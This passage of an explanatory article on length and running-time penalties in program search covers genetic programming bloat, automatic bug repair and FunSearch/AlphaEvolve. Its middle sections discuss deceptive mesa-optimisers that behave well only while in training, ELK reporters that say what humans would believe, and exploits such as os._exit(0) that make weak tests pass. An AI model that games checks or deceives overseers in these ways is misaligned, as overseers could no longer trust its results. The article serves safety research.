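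A program's length also depends on the language and its libraries. Changing the language can shift description length by up to roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A translator can be far longer than a program of 8 or 200 tokens, so the choice of language can decide the ranking of programs this small. `os._exit(0)` is short because Python's standard library includes it, and `Yes` is short because Python lets a class redefine equality. In a language that offered only arithmetic, comparisons and loops over the list, nobody could write either. If the language also had a built-in function for streaks, the honest program would need only a few tokens. The choice of language can therefore stop a general exploit that no choice of λ can.

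### Programs that contain a search of their own

A short program can also run a large search, since "try every plan and keep the best" takes only a few lines. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call it mesa-optimization when a learned model is itself an optimiser, and worry that its objective may differ from the one used to train it.

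Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives an argument that length penalties encourage deception. Many powerful optimisers have short descriptions, provided they can use enormous amounts of computation, so the shortest program for a sufficiently complex task is probably an optimiser. Many such optimisers would perform well in training in order to be selected, perhaps so that they could pursue their own objective later. Most possible objectives, especially the very simple ones, are not what the designer wanted, so the shortest program that does well is likely to be an optimiser with the wrong objective.

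However, this program must check whether it is still in training, which takes time. An honest program doesn't need that check, so a penalty on running time might succeed where a penalty on length fails.

### Penalizing running time instead

In the shop example, a penalty on running time brings back the problem the length penalty solved. Suppose there are 100 test lists of 1,000 numbers, each beginning with a different positive number. A special-casing program can store the answers and look them up by the first number alone, while a function that computes the answers has to read the whole list. The table below shows the scores after subtracting either 0.001 points per token or 0.0001 points per operation.

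| Program | Tokens | Operations per list | Score with length penalty | Score with time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line function | 41 | about 3,500 | 0.959 | 0.650 |
| Table of 100 answers | 415 | about 3 | 0.585 | 1.000 |
| `os._exit(0)` | 8 | about 2 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

With both penalties subtracted, the honest function scores 0.609, narrowly ahead of the table of answers at 0.585. The exit program still scores 0.992 because it is both short and fast.

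The speed prior penalizes running time only by its logarithm, so doubling the time adds just one bit. A brute-force search through a trillion possibilities adds about 40 bits, the same as five characters of code. If checking for the end of training lengthens a run by 1 per cent, it adds about 0.014 bits. A penalty that grows this slowly would rarely determine whether an honest program or a deceptive one is selected.

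A stricter approach picks the program that uses the least computation. Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asks whether this would be safe. He uses "daemon" to mean an optimiser that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal, and that may stop predicting well when conditions change. He is fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs and ignores running time, but he suspects that they aren't a problem for the smallest boolean circuit that solves a task.

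A boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates. Each gate runs once per input, so the number of gates measures both the size of the circuit and the total work it does. Storing a table of answers takes many gates, and so does checking whether training has ended.

Christiano's intuition is that a daemon does unnecessary work. If part of the circuit reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion and would be unable to later reach a different one. The obvious way to prove this is to give a procedure that takes any daemon and removes the unnecessary reasoning, but the daemon's parts may be tangled together or even cryptographically scrambled, so that no efficient procedure can separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, but proving it would take a different kind of argument. Christiano also acknowledges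 that nobody has a precise definition of a daemon.

### Hubinger's deceptive circuit

Hubinger argues that the answer to Christiano's question is no, given two premises. The first is that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average performance learns by searching for a good policy, then runs that policy. Each task might be to classify a picture, given some labelled examples. The second is that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

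The construction then merges the set into one large task. One of the original tasks is selected at random at the start, and its states, actions and rewards apply throughout. Average performance on the large task equals average performance on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. When the bad task is selected, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

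The original hope has a gap because the fastest way to search for a policy doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. The designer penalizes the circuit as a whole, but the circuit may use a different standard for its own search, such as simplicity. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means. It would work for any other property, and the circuit doesn't have to perform a search. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, merging the tasks gives a single task whose smallest circuit has it. The converse is trivial, since a single task is already a set of one. On this reading, the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent without resolving either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the details about search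 are there to make the premises plausible.

Another commenter doubted the first premise. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody could find. If minimality removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove unnecessary learning, leaving a circuit with the finished policy built in. That circuit could identify the task and then run the right policy for it.

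Hubinger answers that stored solutions take up more room as tasks are added, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, a general method such as gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, works better than a list of answers for minimizing a great many different convex functions (roughly, bowl-shaped ones). The commenter accepted that a list would do worse on an unlimited range of tasks, but still expected a set of good direct rules to beat learning. Neither side proved its case. Hubinger concludes only that a penalty on computation can't be the whole solution but might be part of one.

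### Honest answers and convincing answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, also discusses both penalties, in a problem that doesn't depend on a hidden optimiser. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

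People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond but makes the camera show it still in place, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

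A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator when the predictor is small and the simulator when it is large. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world. But the translator gets longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same length. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes a million bits and the translator takes one bit for every thousand variables in the predictor. Then the translator is shorter until the predictor reaches a billion variables, and longer after that.

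A penalty on running time is more likely to work than a penalty on complexity. The simulator has to run the human model even to answer one question, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But in a predictor with 10^13 variables, almost any answer may require looking at many of them, and the human model may run quickly on the training cases. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves more hope than the one against complexity penalties, because sufficiently hard training questions might make simulation too slow to compete, but they leave the question open.

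They also try penalizing the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor should compute what happens to the diamond before it computes the finished picture, so this penalty ought to favour the translator. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if no one will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, so the reporter can output that answer before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

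The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar weakness in some later proposals. A bad reporter can treat the predictor's internal state as a random number and use it to choose one of the stories that fit the video. This reporter is much simpler and faster than the direct translator whenever the human simulator is.

These counterexamples are worst cases, because Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails in any coherent scenario, however unlikely. They show that the penalties give no guarantee, but not how often the penalties would fail. Program length still matters when people score code by looking at its results, because a program that predicts what the judge will approve can be shorter than one that does the job. A length penalty would then favour the program that predicts approval.

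### Why simplicity doesn't identify preferences

A length penalty also doesn't solve the problem of learning a goal from human behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this in 2018 by splitting behaviour into a reward, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same actions.

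Suppose a shop manager always orders umbrellas too late. Perhaps she wants to have them in stock and is bad at planning. But three other explanations fit just as well:

- She plans perfectly, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- She wants the opposite of what the first explanation says, and always chooses the worst way to get it.

Each of these consists of a description of her behaviour plus a short fixed instruction, so all three are at most a constant longer than the shortest possible explanation. The sensible explanation can't be much shorter, because it must also reproduce everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably longer, since it also contains information about which of her actions are mistakes. Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because the four explanations agree about every order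 she places. To choose between them, the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which neither the data nor a preference for simplicity can supply.

### Doubts about trained networks

The arguments about daemons concern the shortest program or the smallest circuit, and ordinary training finds neither. Designers usually fix a neural network's number of parameters and its computation per input before training, so all the candidates have the same size and roughly the same running time. The usual complexity penalty applies to the size of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but a network with small weights need not correspond to a short program. Hubinger warns that the argument about short optimisers doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning. Christiano thinks his question about circuits has little importance in itself, because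 practical learning methods nearly always favour simplicity as well as speed.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raised a broader objection in 2024. The claim that most possible objectives are wrong is a counting argument, and they pointed out that similar counting would predict that neural networks can't generalise at all. Far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than work on it, yet trained networks often work. The outcome depends on which solutions training tends to reach, and counting the possibilities doesn't settle that.

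For learned code, a penalty can count the program's length directly, so the assumptions about length fit better than they do for networks. A program of 200 tokens also has little room for a model of its own training or a plan to behave differently later, unless it calls something much larger. `return ask_model(xs)` has five tokens, and a penalty that counts only those leaves out the billions of parameters in the language model behind the call. The Occam bound still holds if the model existed before the tests, but an auditor who reads all five tokens learns almost nothing about what the program will do.

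## Experiments with evolved programs and automatic bug repair

Much of the early evidence on length penalties comes from genetic programming, where programs readily grow unless something limits their size. Most genetic programming systems create new programs by crossover, which replaces a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree from another.

### Why evolved programs grow

*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) reviews five explanations of bloat and reports that researchers haven't agreed on any single one. One explanation is that long programs outnumber short ones with the same score. The other four concern crossover.

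The first of these is that idle code protects a program. Lissovoi and Oliveto give the example of code inside an `if` whose condition is never true. If nine tenths of a program's nodes are idle, about nine cuts in ten leave its score intact, while any cut can damage a program with no idle code. Programs with idle code therefore pass on their scores more reliably, so idle code spreads even though it doesn't raise the score.

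A second explanation is that idle code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees. Replacing a small idle subtree with one of ordinary size does no harm and makes the program longer. Removing a large subtree would make the program shorter, but would probably remove working code too. Harmless changes therefore lengthen programs on average. A third explanation extends this by relating the depth of a cut to the score of the offspring, since cuts near the leaves usually change less.

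The last explanation is that crossover spreads out program sizes. Repeated crossover doesn't change the average size, but it produces many tiny programs and a few large ones. The tiny programs can't perform the task, so selection removes them and the average size rises.

If idle code protects programs during the search, removing it then does some harm. Dabhi and Chaudhary report that simplifying programs during a run can make the population converge too early on a mediocre solution.

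### Setting the penalty from the population

A fixed λ is hard to choose, and according to Dabhi and Chaudhary it only partly controls average program size as a run goes on. In *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, Poli and McPhee (2008) use Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes a trait's average, to derive their rule for recomputing λ during the run.

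The derivation is short. Suppose program i has size sᵢ and score fᵢ, and leaves fᵢ/f̄ copies on average, where f̄ is the population's mean score. For N programs, the expected mean size in the next generation is

(1/N) Σ sᵢfᵢ / f̄ = s̄ + Cov(s, f) / f̄

because the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Mean size therefore rises whenever larger programs tend to score higher. Crossover that swaps subtrees between two parents doesn't alter this, since one offspring gains what the other loses.

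Now put f − λs in place of f. The covariance becomes

Cov(s, f − λs) = Cov(s, f) − λ Var(s)

which is zero when λ = Cov(s, f) / Var(s). With that weight, the expected mean size stays where it is.

If the program sizes in a population of four have a variance of 125 and a covariance with the scores of 27.5, then λ = 27.5/125 = 0.22.

| Size | Score | Expected copies without penalty | Score − 0.22 × size | Expected copies with penalty |
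|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 9 | 1.13 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 11 | 1.38 | 2.2 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, the expected mean size rises from 25 to 28.4. With it, the mean stays at exactly 25.

A designer can also choose a different target. To change the mean size by Δ, the same algebra gives

λ = (Cov(s, f) − Δf̄) / (Var(s) − Δs̄)

λ falls to about 0.15 for growth of two nodes in this population. Poli and McPhee report that they tightly controlled average program size in their experiments, even when they let programs grow in some phases of a run and forced them to shrink in others.

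The table also shows that this control can favor a worse program, since the one with the best score, 11, now leaves fewer copies than the one that scores 8. The formula cancels the average advantage of size whether the extra code was idle or improved the score. It can even reward length. If a short exploit such as `Yes` gives the smallest programs the highest scores, the covariance is negative, so λ is negative too, and the rule adds points for size to stop the average size from falling.

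### Idle code that a search needs

Luke and Panait's tie-break never gives up score for brevity, so it avoids the problem in the table. *Lexi2* (de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) combined it with lexicase selection, which picks parents by going through the tests in a random order and keeping only the best performers on each. On four problems, programs became significantly shorter and scores never got worse, and on two of the four, scores improved significantly.

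But a tie-break can also stop a search from ever succeeding. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial problem called +c-Majority, in which the trees don't compute anything. Each leaf is labelled with a positive or negative copy of one of n variables, and a tree gets a point for every variable whose positive leaves outnumber its negative ones by at least c.

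Suppose c is 2 and the tree has no leaf for variable 7. Adding one positive leaf makes the tree longer without raising the score, so the tie-break rejects it. A second positive leaf would raise the score, but the search can't add it because the first was rejected. The only other way to gain a positive leaf is to replace a leaf that isn't contributing to the score, but Kötzing and colleagues show by counting that some variable is always left without a positive leaf. If the search makes one edit per round, c is greater than 1 and the first tree has fewer than n leaves, then with probability 1 the search never reaches the maximum score.

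They also ran the search 100 times for each of several values of n, with c = 2 and initial trees of 10n leaves, larger than the proof covers. The search always failed with the tie-break, but without it found the maximum in roughly 28n log n evaluations. To succeed, the search had to be able to add a useless leaf and keep it until it added a second one.

Ordinary code has the same structure wherever two lines are useful only together. To report when the longest streak began, the shop program needs one line that stores a starting day and another that returns it. A search that adds one line at a time and prefers the shorter of two equally good programs discards whichever line it adds first. Adding both at once avoids this problem but is much less likely to happen. In +c-Majority, a search that can add c leaves in one step has only a chance on the order of n^(−c) of adding the right ones.

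Kötzing and colleagues also construct a problem with the opposite result. In 2/3-SuperMajority, a variable counts if at least two thirds of its leaves are positive, and each further positive leaf earns a small and shrinking bonus. Without a tie-break, the tree fills with leaves that earn these bonuses. As it grows, an edit becomes less likely to hit any particular negative leaf, and a fixed share of the variables almost certainly never counts. With the tie-break, the search almost certainly gets every variable to count in a little over n² rounds. On a third problem, with the two-thirds rule but no bonus, the search succeeded both with and without the tie-break, and was faster with it.

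So the effect of the same rule depends on whether progress requires passing through longer programs or shorter ones, which a designer seldom knows in advance. Kötzing and colleagues propose keeping several trees, joining two whole trees, and then pruning the result with the tie-break on. Different trees happen to start with different variables covered, so joining two trees combines their variables without useless intermediate steps. This method solves all three problems efficiently, though Kötzing and colleagues describe this form of crossover as far from practical use.

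### Deleting code after the search

Simplifying a program only after the search has finished lets the search use idle code along the way. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tested how this simplification affects a program's behaviour on new cases. They used PushGP, a genetic programming system whose language, Push, accepts instructions in any order, so a program still runs after losing any piece. PushGP doesn't show the usual steady growth in program size over a run, but its programs still contain a lot of removable code.

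The procedure is hill climbing. It makes a small random deletion, runs the program on all the training cases, and keeps the shorter version only if every error is the same as before. Helmuth and colleagues repeated this for 10,000 steps, which costs as much as ten generations of a search with 1,000 programs. They compared five ways of choosing the change:

- Program simplification removes one or two pieces of the program itself, or sometimes a pair of brackets.
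- Genome simplification works on the list of genes from which PushGP builds the program, and silences one to four of them.
- Genome-Backtracking also switches a silenced gene back on from time to time, in case an early deletion blocks better ones.
- Genome-Noop sometimes replaces an instruction with one that does nothing, because some Push programs use the number of waiting instructions as a constant.
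- Genome-Backtracking-Noop combines the last two.

The experiment started with about 900 programs that had passed all their training cases, on 24 problems taken mostly from introductory programming homework. Each method simplified each program 100 times. Most programs shrank to half their size or less. The share that passed every unseen test rose from 65 per cent before simplification to 76 per cent afterwards.

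The gain came from programs that had been failing. About 34 per cent of their simplified versions passed the unseen tests, while only about 1.2 per cent of the simplified versions of good programs failed. These percentages are based on nearly 450,000 simplified versions, but those were produced by repeatedly simplifying the same 900 programs, and many came from a few easy problems.

On every problem except Double Letters, each method either raised the share of programs that passed or left it unchanged. Helmuth and colleagues comment on five of the problems.

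| Problem | Starting programs | Effect on unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 93 | Improved by as much as 25 per cent |
| Count Odds | 8 | No gain possible, since all 8 already passed |
| Checksum | 5 | No change |
| Vectors Summed | 1 | No change |
| Double Letters | 6 | Got worse because of one program |

On Double Letters, simplification did not harm five of the six programs. Of the sixth program's simplified versions, only 37 of 100 from Program simplification and 45 of 100 from Genome simplification passed the unseen tests. The original program evidently contained code that was needed for the unseen cases but not for the training cases.

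The method removes only code that makes no difference on any training case, so it can repair only faults caused by such code. For example, the shop function might have a stray line that resets `run` to zero whenever a day's profit is exactly 1,000. If no training list contains 1,000, deleting the line changes nothing in training and corrects the function. A branch that hard-codes the answer to a training case has to stay, because deleting it would produce an error. This fits the finding that the five problems with the worst results on unseen tests were among those whose programs remained largest after simplification. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that such programs consist of many pieces fitted to individual cases. Failing programs that shrank below a size of about 25 were much more likely to start passing.

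Program simplification produced the smallest programs but ranked last of the five methods on unseen tests, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its programs may be smaller because it removes brackets. The experiment provides no evidence that removing the last few symbols improves results on unseen tests. Helmuth and colleagues recommend always simplifying PushGP's results with some method. They don't recommend this for every kind of genetic programming, because in many languages removing a random piece of a program breaks it.

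### The shortest of many runs

Rosin (2019), in *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, rewards short programs during the search, but only once they are correct. His system, MAKESPEARE, writes programs in a language close to a processor's own instructions. For most of the problems, a program has 32 slots for instructions. It earns a point for each correct number in its output and, once everything is correct, another point for each slot that executes nothing. A program therefore can't raise its score by giving up correct output to become shorter.

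Rosin compared three groups of programs that had passed all their training cases, averaging over the 18 problems that the system solved:

| Programs | Share that passed every unseen test |
|---|---|
| All those accepted during the runs | 79.9% |
| The final, simplified program of each run | 84.3% |
| Final programs from runs that reached the minimal size | 100% |

The increase from 79.9 to 84.3 per cent comes from comparing earlier and later programs from the same runs, and 17 of the 18 problems showed an increase. This agrees with Helmuth and colleagues' result on a very different language.

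The 100 per cent figure is harder to interpret because Rosin picked those runs by their outcome. For each problem, he ran the search 30 or 100 times and kept only the runs whose program was as short as the shortest from any run. This is a sensible way to choose a program, and it uses no extra test data. But it doesn't show that pushing the other runs harder towards brevity would have corrected them. Perhaps some runs found the right algorithm, which happened to be short, and others found a clumsier one that had no short form. Length would then identify the correct programs without being the reason they were correct. To find out whether the bonus helps, someone would have to run the same search with and without it.

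The figure also includes few programs from some problems. Only one of 100 runs on Mirror Image, one of 100 on Sum of Squares, and one of 30 on Fast Sort ended with a program that passed the unseen tests. Since every minimal program passed those tests, each of these problems can have contributed at most one minimal program.

On Fast Sort, no program met the original time limit on the large unseen lists, which had up to 100,001 numbers. The shortest program passed only after Rosin chose a looser limit, taken from the analysis of simple sorting methods. The result is still impressive, because that program was comb sort, a known method that is fast in practice.

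These programs also had no easy way to cheat. They could only do arithmetic, compare, copy and jump, using the memory they were given and running under a time limit. The language had no equivalent of `Yes` or `os._exit(0)`. If a three-instruction exploit had existed, the runs that reached the minimal size would have been the ones to find it.

Special-casing did cause trouble. Rosin compared his method with basic hill climbing, which accepts any change that scores at least as well. On Collatz Numbers, where the program has to count the steps in a number sequence, basic hill climbing collected small pieces of code that each got a few more training cases right. It ended up with a complex program that jumped between constant answers, and none of its 30 runs succeeded. With up to 200 training cases and only 32 slots, the program could not hard-code every answer, as the Occam bound would lead one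 to expect, but special-casing still trapped the search.

Changing when the search accepts improvements helped. MAKESPEARE tries a long series of candidates, moving among those that score no worse than a threshold, and only at the end of the series adopts the best one it has seen. This favours large gains over small ones, and large gains are more likely to come from a real pattern. With this change, 60 per cent of runs on Collatz Numbers succeeded. The success rate rose from 5 to 60 per cent on a slow sorting problem but fell from 65 to 36 per cent on one of the easier problems.

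Other work in genetic programming finds a weaker connection between size and performance on new cases. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite evidence that bloat and overfitting are independent, so reducing one may not reduce the other. Some researchers therefore penalize what a program does instead of how long it is. One such measure estimates the minimum degree of a polynomial that approximates the program's output. It penalizes even a short formula if its output swings up and down between the training points. Helmuth and colleagues acknowledge the contrary results and suggest that curve fitting may differ from the programming exercises they studied.

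### Repairs that remove the feature

Automatic bug repair starts from a program that people wrote, and a preference for small changes can favor repairs that delete a feature instead of fixing it. Suppose a shop's program crashes while printing a report for a branch with no sales. Deleting the line that prints the report stops the crash and makes the program one line shorter. If no test checks the report, the repaired program passes all the tests.

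GenProg, which applied genetic programming to bug repair, is the best-known example. It takes a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and alters the code until all the tests pass. In an anecdote that Joel Lehman and colleagues collected in 2018, GenProg had to repair a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

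Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that this was nearly the norm. They rechecked the published patches of GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, first for plausibility and then for correctness. A patch is plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every test used to validate the patch, and correct if it removes the defect.

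| System | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most of the drop from the first column of numbers to the second has the same cause as the exit exploit. Some tests checked only that the program finished with exit code zero and never compared its output with the right answer.

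The last column shows how many patches amount to removing a line or block, or to inserting a single `return` or `exit` that skips what follows. Many looked more complicated than that. Some removed wanted features, and others removed safety checks, which opened the program to attacks that overflow its memory. Qi and colleagues also note that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes by the developers, not bugs.

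They then built Kali, a system that can do little except delete functionality. It removes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return`. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other three systems, which used more elaborate searches.

GenProg ended up deleting code even without a length penalty. A single deletion is one of the easiest edits for a random search to find, and the score gave the search little guidance towards anything better. For most of these defects, only one test failed at the start, so a candidate either passed that test or showed no progress. A penalty on program length would have further rewarded deleting code. A penalty on the size of the change would not reward deletion as such, but it would still penalize a one-line deletion less than the ten-line repair that a bug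 may need.

DirectFix, which Sergey Mechtaev, Jooyong Yi and Abhik Roychoudhury presented in 2015, deliberately uses the second kind of penalty. It turns the program and its tests into a logical formula, then uses a solver to find a repair that passes the tests while keeping as much of the original code as possible. Keeping the original code makes sense because most of a working program is right, so its text is evidence of what the programmers intended. It also gives reviewers less to read. But a repair only has to pass the tests, so if the tests are weak, the smallest change that passes them can be wrong.

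Researchers had earlier asked why GenProg's patches were so much simpler than those people wrote for the same bugs. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches were wrong, and that people wrote complex ones because the bugs required them. They also reinterpret an earlier experiment in which developers maintained code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human patches, and with less effort. That result is more plausible given that most of the patches only deleted something. The patches were short and easy to work with, but working with them did not amount to auditing them, and the experiment gave no indication that any of the developers had noticed they were incorrect.

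Better tests stopped the bad patches. Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed each incorrect patch, corrected the faulty checks, and ran GenProg again on those defects. It produced no patches, perhaps partly because it had no correct ones within reach. A later system, SPR, searched a space containing correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's space. Another system, Prophet, learned the features of successful repairs from a large collection of human patches and used them to rank its candidates. It produced correct patches for 14 defects. Like a complexity penalty, this ranking expresses a preference among programs that pass the tests, but it favours resemblance to good repairs over brevity.

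Qi and colleagues still think deletion patches can help a developer diagnose a bug before writing the real repair. Kali's patches often identify the exact lines that need changing, and a one-line deletion is easier to interpret than a complicated patch that does the same thing.

Edward Smith and colleagues measured overfitting in repair more directly in 2015. They ran repair systems on small programs written by students, each with two independent sets of tests, and gave the systems only one set. Many patches that passed this set failed tests in the other. Patches written by language models have the same problem. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu re-examined patches that had counted as solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. Some failed other tests that the projects' developers had written, and others behaved differently from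 the developers' repair.

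## Experiments in which language models write the programs

Genetic programming edits code at random, and most random edits break it. Newer systems use a language model to make the edits, since it usually writes code that runs and can use methods from its training text. The best known are FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve.

Both keep an archive of programs with their scores. In each round, the system picks some high-scoring programs as parents and shows them to the language model, which writes an altered version. An evaluator supplied by the user runs the new program and scores it, and the program joins the archive, where it may become a parent in turn. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, compare the two systems:

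| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel |
| Language-model samples per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several at once |

### Does the search favour simple solutions?

FunSearch mildly favors shorter programs. If several stored programs have identical scores on every test, it is more likely to choose a shorter one as a parent. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues conjectured that most problems people care about have structured solutions, which a program can describe concisely. They wrote that the method, in a loose sense, looks for solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity. One of their results was a set of more than 200,000 vectors that a few lines of code can generate.

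Georgiev and colleagues make a similar argument about graphs. The best graph with 50 vertices and no cycles of length three or four has a short, elegant description. An ordinary search, which adds and removes edges, can get stuck on one of many mediocre graphs that may have no such description, while a search over programs might never come across them. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and don't test it.

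The argument applies less well to what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, which is how they mostly used AlphaEvolve. In this mode, each evolved program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Compact code can then produce output that is not compact. On one problem about functions, search mode raised the best known bound from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 parts, so irregular that it is difficult to plot. Georgiev and colleagues accept that search mode makes the process harder to interpret, but point out that people can still study the final object.

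Georgiev and colleagues' work on the Kakeya needle problem suggests that requiring programs to be legible can worsen their results. The task is to arrange n thin triangles, each leaning in a slightly different direction, so that they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, with n fixed, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction by Keich within five to ten steps, or one to two hours. The researchers then asked for concise, human-readable algorithms that work for any n and avoid black-box optimisation. The resulting programs did worse than Keich's construction when n was large.

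They caught up only after the prompt suggested Keich's construction as a starting point. The covered area still jumped whenever n passed a power of two. Drawings showed that this happened because one triangle was placed far from the others, and another prompt reduced the problem. Part of the initial shortfall may come from requiring one program to handle every n, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much performance is lost by requiring readable programs.

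A program can appear general but work only on the kinds of input used to test it. In one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that works for all n, but the evaluator used only perfect squares. It found programs that are optimal for every perfect square but unreliable for other values of n. A length penalty would make this harder to correct, because code to handle those other values would lengthen the program without raising its score.

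Concise constructions can also take a lot of work to check. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, another AI system, Deep Think, derived an exact formula for the size of the evolved sets. The researchers could compare the formula with the real sizes for several primes, and in one case a third system, AlphaProof, produced a formal proof. In four dimensions, the formula had an error term connected with elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, so comparing sizes for a few primes couldn't confirm it. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

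### Models of play with two scores

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They made the programs' simplicity an explicit objective.

The human data came from an earlier study in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the opponent's play and exploited them. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In November and December 2025, Wang and colleagues had four language models play under closely matched conditions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each model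 played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices.

A candidate program receives both players' last moves, the reward and its own stored state. It returns a weight for each of the three possible next moves. It can have up to ten adjustable parameters, which an inner loop fits to the data by gradient descent. In the outer loop, Gemini 2.5 Flash edits the code, starting from a program that gives all three moves equal weight.

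The first score is cross-validated likelihood. The evaluator fits the parameters on half of the training games, measures how much probability the program assigns to the moves made in the other half, and swaps the halves. The second score is Halstead effort, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve keeps a Pareto front of the two scores.

A more common penalty would have done nothing here. The Bayesian information criterion, which Milena Rmus and colleagues used for similar work in 2025, is

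k ln n − 2 ln L

for k fitted parameters, n data points and likelihood L. All of Wang and colleagues' programs have the same k and n, so the first term adds the same amount to each and can't change their order.

Halstead effort does separate them, but it partly works against the prompt's instruction to put each computational step on its own line. Under the counting rules used for the shop function, `score = value * weight + bias` has an effort of about 29. Splitting it into `product = value * weight` and `score = product + bias` raises the effort to 54, although many readers would find the second version at least as clear. Long descriptive names and comments don't raise the effort, so the measure avoids the main fault of a character count.

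Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used FunSearch in 2025 to write models of human and animal behaviour, optimising mainly for fit. Wang and colleagues reused much of that procedure, including the limit of ten parameters, and added a complexity penalty as a second objective. They report that the penalty made the programs more interpretable, but this is their own judgement and they did not test it with readers. The two projects also used different data and search systems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

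### How well the programs predict

Wang and colleagues tested the programs on games that had not been used in the search. They ran AlphaEvolve three times on each data set and took the best-fitting program, ignoring simplicity. They compared it with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state after every round, and with an extended version of a standard model from behavioural game theory.

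The programs predicted significantly better than the game-theory model on all five data sets. They matched the network on the human and GPT OSS 120B games and beat it on the other three models' games. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted, while cross-validation and a language model's programming tendencies led the search to programs that generalise.

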